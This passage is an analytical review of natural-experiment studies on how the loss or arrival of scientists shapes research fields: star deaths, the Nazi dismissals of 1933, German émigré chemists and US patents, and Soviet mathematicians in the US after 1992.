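The gap was filled mostly by working scientists from other specialties, not by the star's established rivals. The researchers sorted non-collaborators' papers by the share of each scientist's earlier work that was in the star's subfields. Papers by experienced scientists who had never published there rose by 12%, and papers by those with up to about 6% of their earlier work there rose by 10%. Scientists with a larger share did not publish more. Very few of the papers came from scientists publishing for the first time, so the newcomers were not Planck's new generation. Some of them later became prominent, and papers by future members of the national academies or future Howard Hughes investigators (holders of a prestigious research appointment) rose by 23%.

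The new papers dealt with the subfield's central questions. The number of papers most similar to the star's own paper rose by 9.5%, while the number of more distant ones hardly changed. But the new papers drew on sources from outside the subfield: the number that cited nothing from within it rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least one earlier article from it did not rise. The new work also relied more on recent literature.

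The evidence that outsiders turned away from the star is weaker. Papers that did not cite the star rose by 16% and papers that cited the star rose by 8%, but the difference could be due to chance. Azoulay told the science magazine Undark, in *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, that "we don't really know" whether the newcomers were turning against the star.

They do not seem to have overthrown much. The authors used an index of disruption that asks whether later papers cite an article alone or together with the older work it drew on:

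disruption = (later papers citing only the article − later papers citing it and its sources) ÷ all later papers citing it.

If ten later papers cite an article and seven of them also cite at least one of its sources, the index is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4, about the average in this sample. An article that made its predecessors obsolete would score close to 1. After a star's death, the increase was concentrated in the middle of the scale, with none among the most disruptive or most conventional papers.

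Unfamiliar sources and modest disruption often go together across science. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that papers drawing on novel combinations of sources tend to score low on disruption, because they carry dominant ideas into new topics instead of replacing them. Among 2,461 papers that existed in more than one version, the disruption score tended to fall when a revision made the sources more unusual. Newcomers with unfamiliar references can therefore change a field's direction without refuting anyone in it.

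### Sudden and expected deaths

*Superstar Extinction* used only sudden deaths for its main estimates. This study pools 185 sudden deaths with 229 that followed a long illness, plus a few whose circumstances are unclear. Herskowitz, who had pancreatic cancer, is among the 229. A star who expects to die can prepare successors, and outsiders can anticipate an opening. The authors accepted this risk to make the estimates more precise.

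The table shows the change in non-collaborators' papers, ranked by citations against all biomedical papers of the same year. Figures in italics are not statistically significant.

| Papers by non-collaborators | All deaths | Expected deaths | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +8.6% | +13.7% | *+2.6%* |
| Least-cited quarter | *−2.8%* | *+4.4%* | *−9.7%* |
| Second quarter | *+0.8%* | +8.5% | *−6.7%* |
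| Third quarter | *+3.1%* | +9.7% | *−3.9%* |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% | +16.3% | *+9.4%* |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% | +23.9% | +27.5% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% | +39.5% | +36.3% |

Sudden deaths alone provide no good evidence that outsiders published more papers. The estimated increase is 2.6%, with a confidence interval from about −7% to 13%. That interval includes the pooled figure, and the gap between sudden and expected deaths may be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in highly cited papers is much stronger, because the rise is almost the same for both kinds of death. But it starts from a low base, since non-collaborators had published an average of only 1.3 top-1% papers per subfield by the time of the star's death.

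The authors also considered whether the stress of being challenged could have contributed to some stars' deaths, which would reverse the causation. Such stress would most likely kill through a heart attack, but excluding the 14% of stars who died of one made the estimates slightly larger, which counts against this explanation.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Stars could have kept outsiders away by turning down their grant applications and manuscripts. But in the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel, and only three had edited a journal. Leaving these stars out of the analysis hardly changed the results. Stars may have used their influence less formally, through a referee's report or a word to a colleague, but the authors think deliberate exclusion is not the main reason outsiders stayed away. According to a summary by the American Economic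 Association, they believe that researchers with different ideas stay away without being told to, because researchers in a field with a star have usually agreed on which questions to ask and how to study them.

The evidence for this kind of deterrence comes from splitting the sample by the stars' citations and grant funding. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations and by 4% after the deaths of the others. When the stars are split by grant funding instead, the rise was 18% for those above the median and 1% for those below it. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, offered Undark a possible explanation. Scientists have more ideas than time, so they may drop one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted, and a prominent opponent adds to that effort.

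In the fields of the more highly cited stars, outsiders also seemed less likely to enter when the star's surviving collaborators had influence over funding. Outsiders' papers rose by 14% if none of these collaborators had recently served on an NIH review panel, but did not rise if at least one had. Close-knit fields, whose members mostly wrote with each other, also attracted fewer newcomers, though that difference was not significant.

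Azoulay and colleagues call all of these subgroup results correlations, not causal effects. Whether a star was well funded or had friends on panels was not random, even if the star's death may have been close to it. Fields with well-funded stars may simply have had more money to attract newcomers after the star died.

The online appendix gives further reasons for caution about deterrence. Among less-cited stars, the result for review panels is reversed, with more entry where collaborators had served on one. For the most decorated stars, members of the national academies and Howard Hughes investigators, the estimated rise is only 3% and indistinguishable from zero. If eminence alone kept people out, their deaths should have the largest effect. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a rise of 13%, so it weakens the case for deterrence without refuting it.

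Other explanations do not require deterrence. Journal editors who received fewer manuscripts from the star's group may have accepted more from strangers, as Undark points out, and some newcomers may not have known that the star had died. Nobody interviewed the newcomers, but surveys of them, or records of rejected manuscripts and grant applications, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

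### Did the stars hold science back?

Much of the press coverage treated the study as a story of renewal, as in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*. Some coverage also exaggerated the numbers. Undark presented the 8.6% and 20% as yearly changes, but they are average differences between the periods before and after the death. A yearly fall of 20% would cut the collaborators' output of papers on these topics by two-thirds within five years.

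Non-collaborators' papers rose by 11% after the deaths of stars aged 60 or younger, but by only 1% after the deaths of older stars. Among highly cited stars, entry was also greater where the star had been working with newer concepts than others in the subfield. These results fit poorly with the popular reading, which also assumes that the stars had grown old and stale. Entry was about twice as large in subfields that had been losing momentum, which does fit that reading. These are subgroup comparisons too, but they give little support to the idea that obstinate old professors had been holding science back until they died.

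Even the rise in highly cited papers does not show that the field did better science. The rise covers only non-collaborators, so measuring the field's overall gain in excellent work would require subtracting the excellent papers that the star and the star's collaborators would have written had the star lived. Citations also shift when a star dies, because an author who would have cited the star's latest article has to cite something else, and a newcomer's paper may be the obvious choice. Papers that connect two specialties can draw citations from both, which makes them more visible but not necessarily more correct.

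The extra papers may also have displaced papers that the newcomers would otherwise have written on other topics. To test this, the authors followed 44,649 non-collaborators who had already published in the stars' subfields. These scientists' total output changed by 0.3% after the star's death, so the authors infer that their extra papers in the star's subfields replaced papers on other topics.

This test is weaker than it sounds. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 13%. More importantly, it leaves out people who first entered after the death, and they account for most of the rise. There was a good reason to exclude them, since selecting people because they entered would build the result into the sample. But it means that displacement among the newcomers is a plausible assumption rather than a finding. If newcomers did leave some of the comparison subfields,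 those subfields lost papers, and the estimated gain is too large.

*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) provides better support for the worry about stars. The researchers followed 28,504 of the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues had constructed, looking for sudden collapses in citations and checking whether the work had spread beyond a small circle of connected scientists. The odds of a collapse were 74% higher in a subfield whose work had spread narrowly (one standard deviation below the average) than in one whose work had spread widely (one standard deviation above). Collapses were also more likely in subfields where stars had written a larger share of the papers.

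Their main illustration is the cardiologist Piero Anversa, who argued that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle. Anversa sat on NIH review panels and refereed hundreds of papers for a leading journal, which gave him a formal power over his field that nearly all of the 452 stars lacked. Other laboratories could not replicate the findings, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. But the general link between stars and collapses is a correlation. Stars may be drawn to fashionable topics that would have lost their appeal anyway, and a loss of citations doesn't prove that the research was wrong.

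These findings may not hold outside biomedicine. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to pure mathematics, where people often work alone or in very small groups, or to particle physics, where whoever controls the equipment may decide who succeeds a star. As a rough test, they separated out the 10% of subfields in their data that rely heavily on large clinical trials, which also need expensive infrastructure. The estimates were similar but too imprecise to be conclusive. *Synergy, not size* (2025) covers a wider range of disciplines and finds that teams with a highly cited author tend to write less disruptive papers, while teams with an author known for disruptive work write more disruptive ones. This is consistent with the idea that eminent scientists don't always take research in new directions, but the study compares teams that scientists chose for themselves, not fields before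 and after a death.

### Credit when the volume stays the same

Suppose a foundation wants to know how much a biologist who has died mattered to their field. If it asks the biologist's collaborators, it will learn that they now publish a fifth fewer papers on the biologist's topics, which would overstate the loss to the field as a whole. If it counts everybody else's papers in the field, it may find no loss at all, but the count would not show most of what changed.

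Counting papers can miss a star's influence on how a field does its research. In an invented example, a subfield publishes 50 papers a year both before and after a star biologist's death. Before the death, 30 of them use the biologist's method and 5 use one from another specialty. Afterwards, 15 use the old method and 20 use the imported one. The death does not change the number of papers, but the biologist's presence had determined which method 15 papers a year used. The biologist was delaying progress if the imported method is better, or sparing the field wasted effort if it leads nowhere, and paper counts cannot show which.

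Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions. They note that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. A field where outsiders can succeed after a star's death may also be attractive largely because of the star's earlier discoveries.

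## Scientists dismissed by Nazi Germany: the departments they left and the fields they joined

Nazi Germany began dismissing scientists from its universities in 1933. Unlike a star scientist's death, which ends one person's research, the dismissals removed many scientists from their departments at once, and most went abroad, where many continued their research. Economists have used the dismissals to measure both what German departments lost and what American research gained.

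### The law of 7 April 1933

Just over two months after coming to power, the Nazi government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service to expel Jews and political opponents from state employment, which included most professorships. The law forced people "not of Aryan descent" into retirement. Under a decree, one Jewish grandparent was enough, so many baptised Christians lost their posts too. The government could also dismiss people for their political past, and it expelled all members of the Communist Party. The ancestry rule exempted people who had been in service since August 1914, fought at the front in the First World War, or lost a father or son in it. Many of those exempted left anyway, and in 1935 the government withdrew the exemption.

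German universities lost 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, about 15%, in 1933 and 1934. The losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 40% of its physicists, but none of its chemists. The mathematician David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister in 1934 that there was really no mathematics left in Göttingen.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) counts 41 dismissed mathematics professors, 18% of Germany's total. They came from 18 of the 33 mathematics departments, and the other 15 lost nobody. The dismissals are a natural experiment because a department's losses depended on its members' ancestry and politics, not on how productive it was about to become. In ten of the 18 affected departments, the dismissals raised the average quality of the staff, because the people who left had published less influential work than those who stayed. If the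 dismissals had targeted either the least productive professors or the best ones, average quality would have moved in the same direction in every affected department.

The dismissals fell mostly on large and eminent departments, so they were not random. The dismissed mathematicians had produced 47% of the profession's citation-weighted publications, far more than their share of the posts. This concentration would bias the results if the eminent departments were going to decline anyway. Waldinger reports several checks showing that affected and unaffected departments followed similar trends before 1933. The regime also changed universities in other ways, for example by limiting enrolment. The central government applied these policies to every university, so comparing departments in the same year largely removes their effect.

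### Doctoral students and their professors

*Quality Matters* covers all 690 students who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. The most talented students went to Göttingen and Berlin, so a simple comparison of students at strong and weak departments would be misleading. Waldinger therefore used the dismissals as an instrument for the quality of each department's staff and for its number of students per professor.

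The study measures a professor's quality by counting citations to their articles published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, then dividing by eight to give a yearly figure. A department's quality is the average over its current members. Since each professor's score is fixed, a department's quality changes only when people leave or arrive. The regression also includes a constant for each department and one for each graduation year.

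The table shows the estimated effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ.

| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of better staff |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had work that others cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
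| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for entire careers, partly because the departments took years to recover. The states had officially retired the dismissed professors and did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair, so many chairs stayed empty. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated immediately and could not continue to supervise their students from abroad.

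The estimates may partly reflect which students came, not only how well the departments trained them. Students often changed universities in those years, and a talented student might have avoided Göttingen after 1933. This matters less for the first few cohorts, since a dissertation took about three years and many of these students had chosen their department before the dismissals. Excluding Jewish students, whom the regime also persecuted, did not change the results.

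One might expect the remaining professors to have suffered as well. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, a study that appeared in its final form in 2012, tested this with a record of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. It relates each professor's yearly publications to the number of colleagues in the department and their average quality:

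publications = a + b × (average quality of colleagues) + c × (number of colleagues) + other terms.

The other terms allow for age, calendar year and lasting differences between departments and between individuals. The dismissals again serve as the instrument.

Neither the quality nor the number of colleagues had a measurable effect on a professor's output in any of the three subjects. The result was the same when an earlier version of the study, Waldinger (2008), counted only colleagues in the same specialty. This check addresses the possibility that departments were too broad a group, since a theoretical physicist may have had little to discuss with an experimental one.

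Losing a coauthor did reduce output. When a coauthor of average quality was dismissed, a physicist's productivity fell by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for an estimate. The losses fell entirely on scientists who had published with the dismissed person in the previous four years. In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, coauthors lost about as much even if the collaboration had ended long before the star died. Some of the loss came from joint papers that were no longer written, but when the dismissed coauthor was very good, the scientist's other output also fell.

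These two results are compatible because colleagues in the same department seldom wrote papers together. Only about 4% of papers in physics, 5% in chemistry and 3% in mathematics had two authors on the staff of the same university. Professors corresponded with people in their specialty across the country, who were often not in their own department. The published version of *Peer Effects in Science* uses the same reasoning to explain why students suffered and professors did not. A doctoral student does not yet have a network outside the university and so depends much more on the local staff.

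The study ends in 1938, only four or five years after most of the dismissals, so it could have missed a slow decline like the one among the coauthors of star scientists who died. But the losses among coauthors in Germany did show up by 1938, so any effect on department colleagues must have been smaller or slower.

### How a department can decline when its remaining members do not

A department can lose output permanently even if nobody who stays becomes less productive. In a hypothetical department, ten professors each write two papers a year, and the government dismisses two of them. The other eight continue as before, so output falls from 20 papers a year to 16. The department fills the vacancies with people who each write one paper a year, which raises output only to 18. Then two of the original eight retire. Good candidates no longer want to join, so the replacements also write one paper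 each, and output falls back to 16. A study of the remaining professors would find no effect, even though the department's output has fallen by a fifth.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissals of stars did much more damage than other dismissals because stars attract other successful scientists. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises Waldinger's earlier work on the dismissals and attributes the departments' decline to weaker hiring rather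 than lower productivity among the people who stayed.

The comparison does not show that people are generally four times as important to research as buildings. The dismissed physicists and mathematicians were better than average, so losing 10% of the staff often meant losing more than 10% of a department's talent, whereas there is no reason to think that bombs were more likely to hit the best laboratories. A university with enough money can also rebuild a laboratory to its old standard, but it may not be able to replace someone like von Neumann, who was among those dismissed.

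More recent studies of arrivals also find that recruitment is important. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2014), in *Why Stars Matter*, found that hiring a star did not raise the total output of a department's existing members. Output rose among those working on related subjects but fell among others. The department benefited mainly by attracting better recruits afterwards. Creanza, in *'Returning Brains'*, studied a 2004 Italian tax break that brought researchers into the country. Productive newcomers raised the average productivity of their academic group. About half of the gain came from their own work, and most of the rest came from better local researchers joining the group rather than from existing members improving.

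Most of what one department loses through hiring goes to other departments. A good chemist who turns down Göttingen, for example, may take a post in Munich. The fall in a department's output therefore overstates what German science lost through hiring after the dismissals, although the country did lose the work of those who emigrated.

### German chemists and American patents

In a 2014 study in the *American Economic Review*, Moser and colleagues mainly examined the effect on the United States, asking whether American inventors patented more in the fields that the émigrés worked in. They chose chemistry rather than physics because chemists patent much of what they invent, while many émigré physicists did secret work on the atomic bomb.

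The study begins with all 535 professors and lecturers in chemistry at German and Austrian universities. Universities dismissed 93 of them between 1933 and 1941, including Austrians after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. Twenty-six of the 93 became professionally active in the United States and another 26 in Britain.

The American patent office sorts inventions into classes, such as one for electrolysis. The 535 chemists received 946 American patents in 166 classes between 1920 and 1970. Sixty of these classes contain at least one patent by an émigré to the United States. The other 106, which have patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés, form the comparison group. Since German academics were active in both groups of fields, comparing them helps to separate the effect of the émigrés' arrival from broader trends in fields where German chemistry was strong.

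The outcome is the number of patents that American inventors received in each class and year, leaving out the émigrés' own patents.

| Patents by American inventors per class and year | 1920–1932 | 1933–1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 comparison classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives 107.8 extra patents per class per year, close to the regression estimate of 105.2. Moser and colleagues then controlled for the number of patents by certain foreign inventors, the age of the class, and whether competing firms in the class had agreed to pool their patents, all of which might affect patenting. This lowered the estimate to 75.4. The comparison classes averaged 240.9 patents a year over the whole period, so the increase is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 47%.

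Two patterns in the data support a causal reading. Before 1933, the émigré classes trailed the comparison classes by a roughly constant margin, and afterwards they overtook them. Classes with more émigré patents also grew more. Those with a single émigré patent gained 17 patents a year, which could be due to chance, while those with three or more gained 130.

But the classification of the fields depends partly on what happened after 1933. An émigré could have moved into a field that was already growing quickly. Even if the émigrés had chosen fields at random, they would have been more likely to have at least one patent in a class where everyone was patenting a lot. In both cases, the comparison would overstate how much growth the émigrés caused.

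### The dismissed chemists' earlier fields as an instrument

The study addresses this problem with an instrumental variable, which is whether any dismissed chemist had received an American patent in the class before 1933. These chemists had chosen their fields before they knew they would lose their posts, and they could not have been responding to American conditions after 1933. The instrument includes chemists who later went to Britain or elsewhere, so it does not depend on who chose the United States. Dismissed chemists had patented in 48 of the 166 classes before 1933.

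The calculation has three steps.

1. A class in which a dismissed chemist had patented was 33.9 percentage points more likely to become an émigré class, after adjusting for the controls. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of this link, is 18, above the conventional minimum of 10.
2. After 1933, American inventors received 57.8 more patents a year in these classes than in the others, a difference of 24%.
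3. If the émigrés were the only reason for that difference, one can divide it by the difference in their presence:

57.8 ÷ 0.339 ≈ 170 extra patents per class and year.

This estimate is 71% of the comparison classes' average, more than twice the original estimate of 31%. It applies only to the classes that émigrés worked in because dismissed chemists had already worked there.

Moser and colleagues interpret the gap between 31% and 71% mainly as negative selection, meaning the United States received less promising chemists or its émigrés ended up in less promising fields. Historical evidence supports both. Britain was the first refuge for many émigrés, and Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent. Antisemitism also limited the choices of those who reached America. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he "looked"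 too Jewish. American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists. If prejudice kept émigrés out of the fastest-growing fields, the simple comparison would understate their effect.

Selection into fields explains the gap better than selection of individuals. If the émigrés to America were less able than those who went to Britain, that would reduce their actual effect on American invention, which both estimates are supposed to measure. But the émigré classes were about four years younger than the comparison classes, and younger fields may grow faster, which is some evidence against negative selection of fields. Personal contacts also influenced who came. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) found in *Persecution and Escape* that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had professional ties to people who had left early, and that those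 early émigrés helped others reach the same destination.

The authors mention two other possible reasons for the gap. Émigré patents are a crude measure of the émigrés' presence in a field, and such measurement error usually pulls a simple estimate toward zero. The effect may also have been larger in the classes the instrumental estimate applies to.

It may also be chance. The 71% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 118%, which easily includes 31%.

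### What else could have raised American patenting in these fields

The instrument is valid only if the dismissed chemists' old fields had no other reason to grow faster in America after 1933. Dividing by 0.339 roughly triples the effect of any other reason on the estimate. If American inventors would have gained 20 extra patents a year in these fields even without the émigrés, the émigrés' true contribution would be (57.8 − 20) ÷ 0.339, or about 112 patents, rather than the estimated 170.

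One possible reason is that the dismissed chemists had worked on promising subjects that American companies would have pursued anyway. Chemistry grew quickly during and after the war, and some branches grew faster than others. Moser and colleagues looked for signs of this in data from before the dismissals. In 1932, classes with and without patents by dismissed chemists were almost exactly the same age and did not differ significantly in their number of patents by foreign inventors. These checks are reassuring but limited, because the average class had only about one such foreign patent in 1932, and a field that was about to take off in America might not have looked unusual yet.

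Reduced German competition is another possible explanation. The dismissals probably weakened German research most in the fields where the dismissed chemists had worked. American firms might have moved into those fields because their German rivals had fallen behind, even if no émigré had come to the United States. That would be an effect of the dismissals on American invention, but not of the émigrés' arrival.

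The professors were part of a much larger migration. More than 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had reached the United States by 1944, including about 2,400 academics. The authors traced 62 younger chemists who had not yet held faculty posts in 1933, 34 of whom moved to America. Most of the younger chemists' patents were in the same classes as the professors' patents. The authors conclude that the professors' fields may represent those of a much broader movement. If so, the 31% measures the whole movement's contribution to those fields, and dividing it by 26 professors would greatly exaggerate each professor's contribution.

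### How much could 13 patent holders have caused?

Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held American patents, 157 in total, and those patents alone define the 60 émigré classes. The other 13 may have influenced American chemists through teaching or consulting, but the study cannot place them in a field.

The estimate is therefore surprisingly large. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes for 38 years comes to about 172,000. Because many patents belong to more than one class, this represents roughly 113,000 separate inventions, or nearly 9,000 for each émigré with a patent. The 71% estimate would imply more than twice as many.

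The émigrés' collaborators account for very few of the extra inventions. Moser and colleagues identified 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré, and another 154 who shared one with those collaborators. The 47 had received 8 patents in the 166 classes before 1933 and received 568 afterwards, mostly in émigré fields. Some increase would be expected, because many of them were probably just starting their careers. The two groups together received about 2,200 patents over the whole period, around 2% of the extra inventions. The rest would have to come from people who learned from the émigrés' publications, students or products, from the wider movement of refugees, or from something unrelated to the émigrés.

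The small number of émigrés also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The study allows for correlated errors within each class over time but otherwise treats the 166 classes as independent. They are not fully independent if one prolific chemist patented in ten of them. If that chemist's specialty boomed for unrelated reasons, all ten classes would appear to show the émigrés' influence. The true uncertainty is therefore probably closer to that of 13 events than of 60. *Superstar Extinction* grouped coauthors by star, but grouping patent classes by émigré would be hard because several émigrés could patent in the same class.

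Trends in individual fields are another reason for doubt. If a field was already gaining two patents a year on the comparison group before 1933, that trend alone would put it 40 patents ahead after 20 years. To allow for this, the authors gave each of the 166 classes its own straight-line trend. They plot yearly results but report no overall percentage. For the 60 émigré classes, the yearly estimates stayed about the same size but became much less precise. Many were no longer statistically significant, though together they still differed clearly from zero.

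The estimates based on the dismissed chemists' earlier fields fell when the trends were added, and the authors acknowledge that their main figures may be too high. The 71% comes from dividing the difference in those fields by 0.339, so if the difference shrinks by a third and the link to the émigrés stays the same, the 71% becomes 47%. The 31% is less fragile than the 71%, but more exposed to the émigrés' own choice of fields.

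The timing of the growth does not settle whether the émigrés caused it. The émigrés' own patents increased around 1940, but the émigré fields' gain on other fields was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many émigrés were retiring. The gradual training of new chemists would produce this pattern, but so would a postwar boom in certain branches of chemistry.

### New inventors, not more productive old ones

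To find out who produced the additional patents, Moser and colleagues traced individual inventors in the text of 1.4 million patents. They first followed 210,410 incumbents, Americans who had patented in at least one of the 166 classes before 1933. Three-quarters of them had only one patent, so their chance of patenting in any year was bound to fall afterwards. It fell from 9.7% to 1.5% for those who worked mostly in émigré fields, and from 9.8% to 1.3% for those who worked mostly in other fields.

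The regressions also show no meaningful benefit to incumbents. With controls for the stage of an inventor's career, having 10% more of one's patents in émigré classes lowered the yearly chance of patenting by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.22 points with the instrument. Without these controls or the instrument, the estimate was slightly positive, so it is safer to conclude that incumbents did not become more productive than to conclude that the émigrés harmed them.

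The growth came from entrants, meaning inventors patenting in a class for the first time. The average number of Americans entering each émigré class rose from 116 a year before 1933 to 179 a year afterwards, while in the comparison classes it fell from 175 to 163. With the usual controls, the émigrés' arrival is associated with 58 additional entrants per class and year, a rise of 35%. Three-quarters of these additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

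The authors take this as a sign that total invention increased, because most of the entrants had not left another branch of chemistry. They also found that inventors with earlier patents moved from émigré fields to comparison fields about as often as they moved the other way, both before and after 1933.

These findings rule out one kind of displacement, but not the kind that happens at the start of a career. For example, a young chemist in 1938 who would otherwise have joined a laboratory working on dyes might instead study with an émigré and patent a method for analysing proteins. The data would include this chemist as a new inventor in the émigré field, with no earlier patents, but would not show that the dye laboratory had lost a recruit. If many chemists made such choices, entry into the comparison fields would fall, as it did, and part of the estimated gain would come from people who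 would otherwise have worked in those fields. The estimate would also count each of these chemists twice, as a gain for the émigré field and a loss for the comparison field.

One advantage of using patents here is that the patent office has no fixed number to award, whereas journals have limited space and universities have limited posts. Those limits may explain why American mathematicians fared worse when Soviet émigrés arrived. An American chemist could benefit from an émigré's ideas without competing for the same few places, so the lack of any gain among incumbents is more surprising in chemistry than it would be in mathematics.

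## Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992

Several hundred Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Americans who worked on the same subjects then published less. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), followed 29,392 American mathematicians through these years and found no clear sign that the émigrés had increased the total output of American mathematics. Sixty years earlier, by contrast, American patenting had grown in the fields where German émigré chemists worked.

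### Seventy years apart

From 1922 until the early 1990s, the Soviet government largely isolated its mathematicians from the West. Officials opened their foreign letters, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad. In 1936, a press campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost only in Soviet journals and in Russian.

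Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects, partly by accident. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov attracted talented students to probability theory and related subjects for four decades, and the United States had nobody comparable. Few Soviet mathematicians chose statistics, which could involve politically sensitive data. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers as the Soviets overall, but the Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics.

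The opening of the borders is a good natural experiment because hardly anyone foresaw it. An American who chose to study differential equations in 1975 did not expect to compete with Soviet mathematicians for jobs. Borjas and Doran count 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for the Soviets who stayed and 6.7 for the Americans. The emigrants' share of the papers published in the United States rose to about 12% in the ten most Soviet-style fields, but stayed below 4% in the ten most American-style ones.

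The Soviet mathematicians brought new ideas as well as competition. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even papers from before the collapse, many of which Americans could already have read in translation, received about 40% more citations from Americans than the earlier trend implied. Americans in Soviet-style fields therefore had more to learn from and more people to compete with, so comparing their output before and after the collapse measures only the net effect.

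### Measuring overlap

Borjas and Doran had to measure how exposed each American was. The American Mathematical Society gave them a database that assigns every paper to one of 63 fields. For each American, they calculated the share of the person's papers in each field before 1990, and compared these shares with the shares of all Soviet papers. They used three measures of overlap:

- the correlation between the two sets of shares;
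- an index of intensity, Σ (American's share in field j) × (Soviet papers in field j) ÷ (Soviet papers in the largest Soviet field);
- an index of similarity, 1 − ½ Σ |American's share in field j − Soviet share in field j|.

Suppose there were only three fields, with 50%, 30% and 20% of Soviet papers. An American with 80% of their papers in the first field and 20% in the third would have a correlation of 0.84, an intensity of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.70.

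The main regression is a difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure instead of two groups:

papers per year = γ(person) + δ(year) + f(experience) + θ × (after 1992) × (overlap).

The coefficient θ is the extra change in yearly output after 1992 for someone with an overlap of 1, compared with someone with an overlap of 0. The comparison group is Americans in fields where the Soviets did little work. Soviet ideas probably did not affect them much, because only 5% of the references in the ten most American-style fields were to papers in Soviet-dominated fields.

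### Fewer papers, and fewer good ones

θ is −0.133 papers a year when overlap is measured by the correlation. Soviet-style fields might have been becoming less popular anyway, so Borjas and Doran also allowed each field its own change in every year. The result was almost the same.

The result depends more on the measure of overlap than they suggest. With the index of intensity, the fall is only 0.047 papers a year (standard error 0.028), which is not quite statistically significant. In the longer run (2000 to 2008), the fall is 0.019 and could easily be zero.

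The choice matters because the index of similarity gives higher scores to people who work in many fields. An American who wrote only on partial differential equations, the largest Soviet field, would score 1 for intensity but only about 0.10 for similarity, since 90% of Soviet papers were on other subjects. Mathematicians who work in many fields also publish far more. The quarter of Americans with the highest similarity would have written over half of all the Americans' papers if earlier patterns had continued. Prolific people have more papers to lose, so some of the estimated effect may reflect a decline among prolific mathematicians that had other causes. The correlation probably has the same problem to a lesser degree.

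The evidence on highly cited papers is stronger. Borjas and Doran counted papers that ranked in the top 10% by citations among all papers of the same year. Among the quarter of Americans with the highest correlation, the expected number of such papers fell by 18% after 1992, while the quarter with the lowest showed no clear change. (The article's text gives 20.4% and attributes it to the top 5%, but the coefficient of −0.204 belongs to the top 10% and converts to 18%.) The fall occurred only among people who never wrote a paper with an émigré. Those who did continued at their earlier rate. They might have done well anyway, since émigrés could choose their coauthors.

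Among mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, complete overlap with Soviet research roughly tripled the chance of stopping publishing in any given year. Overlap made no significant difference among more experienced mathematicians.

Complete overlap, compared with none, also made Americans 17 percentage points more likely to change institutions. The evidence that they moved to lower-ranked institutions is weaker. People who left an institution that hired an émigré dropped much further in the rankings than other movers. But elite institutions hired many of the émigrés, most moves from an elite institution are downward, and the regression did not adjust for the standing of the institution that people left. Overlap had no statistically clear effect on how far movers fell in the rankings.

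### Where "about a third" comes from

The article's best-known number is that the Soviet influx reduced the average American mathematician's productivity by about a third. The calculation is short. A loss of 0.13 papers a year over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008 comes to 2.2 papers, and the average American published 6.8 in that time:

0.13 × 17 ≈ 2.2, and 2.2 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 32%.

The estimated loss of 0.13 papers a year is the difference between a mathematician whose work was perfectly correlated with Soviet research and one whose work was not correlated with it at all. Few Americans were close to a perfect correlation. Of the ten who published the most between 1960 and 1989, Avner Friedman had the highest correlation, 0.63, which implies a loss of 1.4 papers over 17 years. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a predicted loss of 0.2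 papers over the same period, or 3% of the average output.

The loss of roughly a third therefore applies to an extreme case, and the article was wrong to apply it to the average American. The article's estimates of total output, which use a different method, also imply a much smaller average loss.

### Did American mathematics grow?

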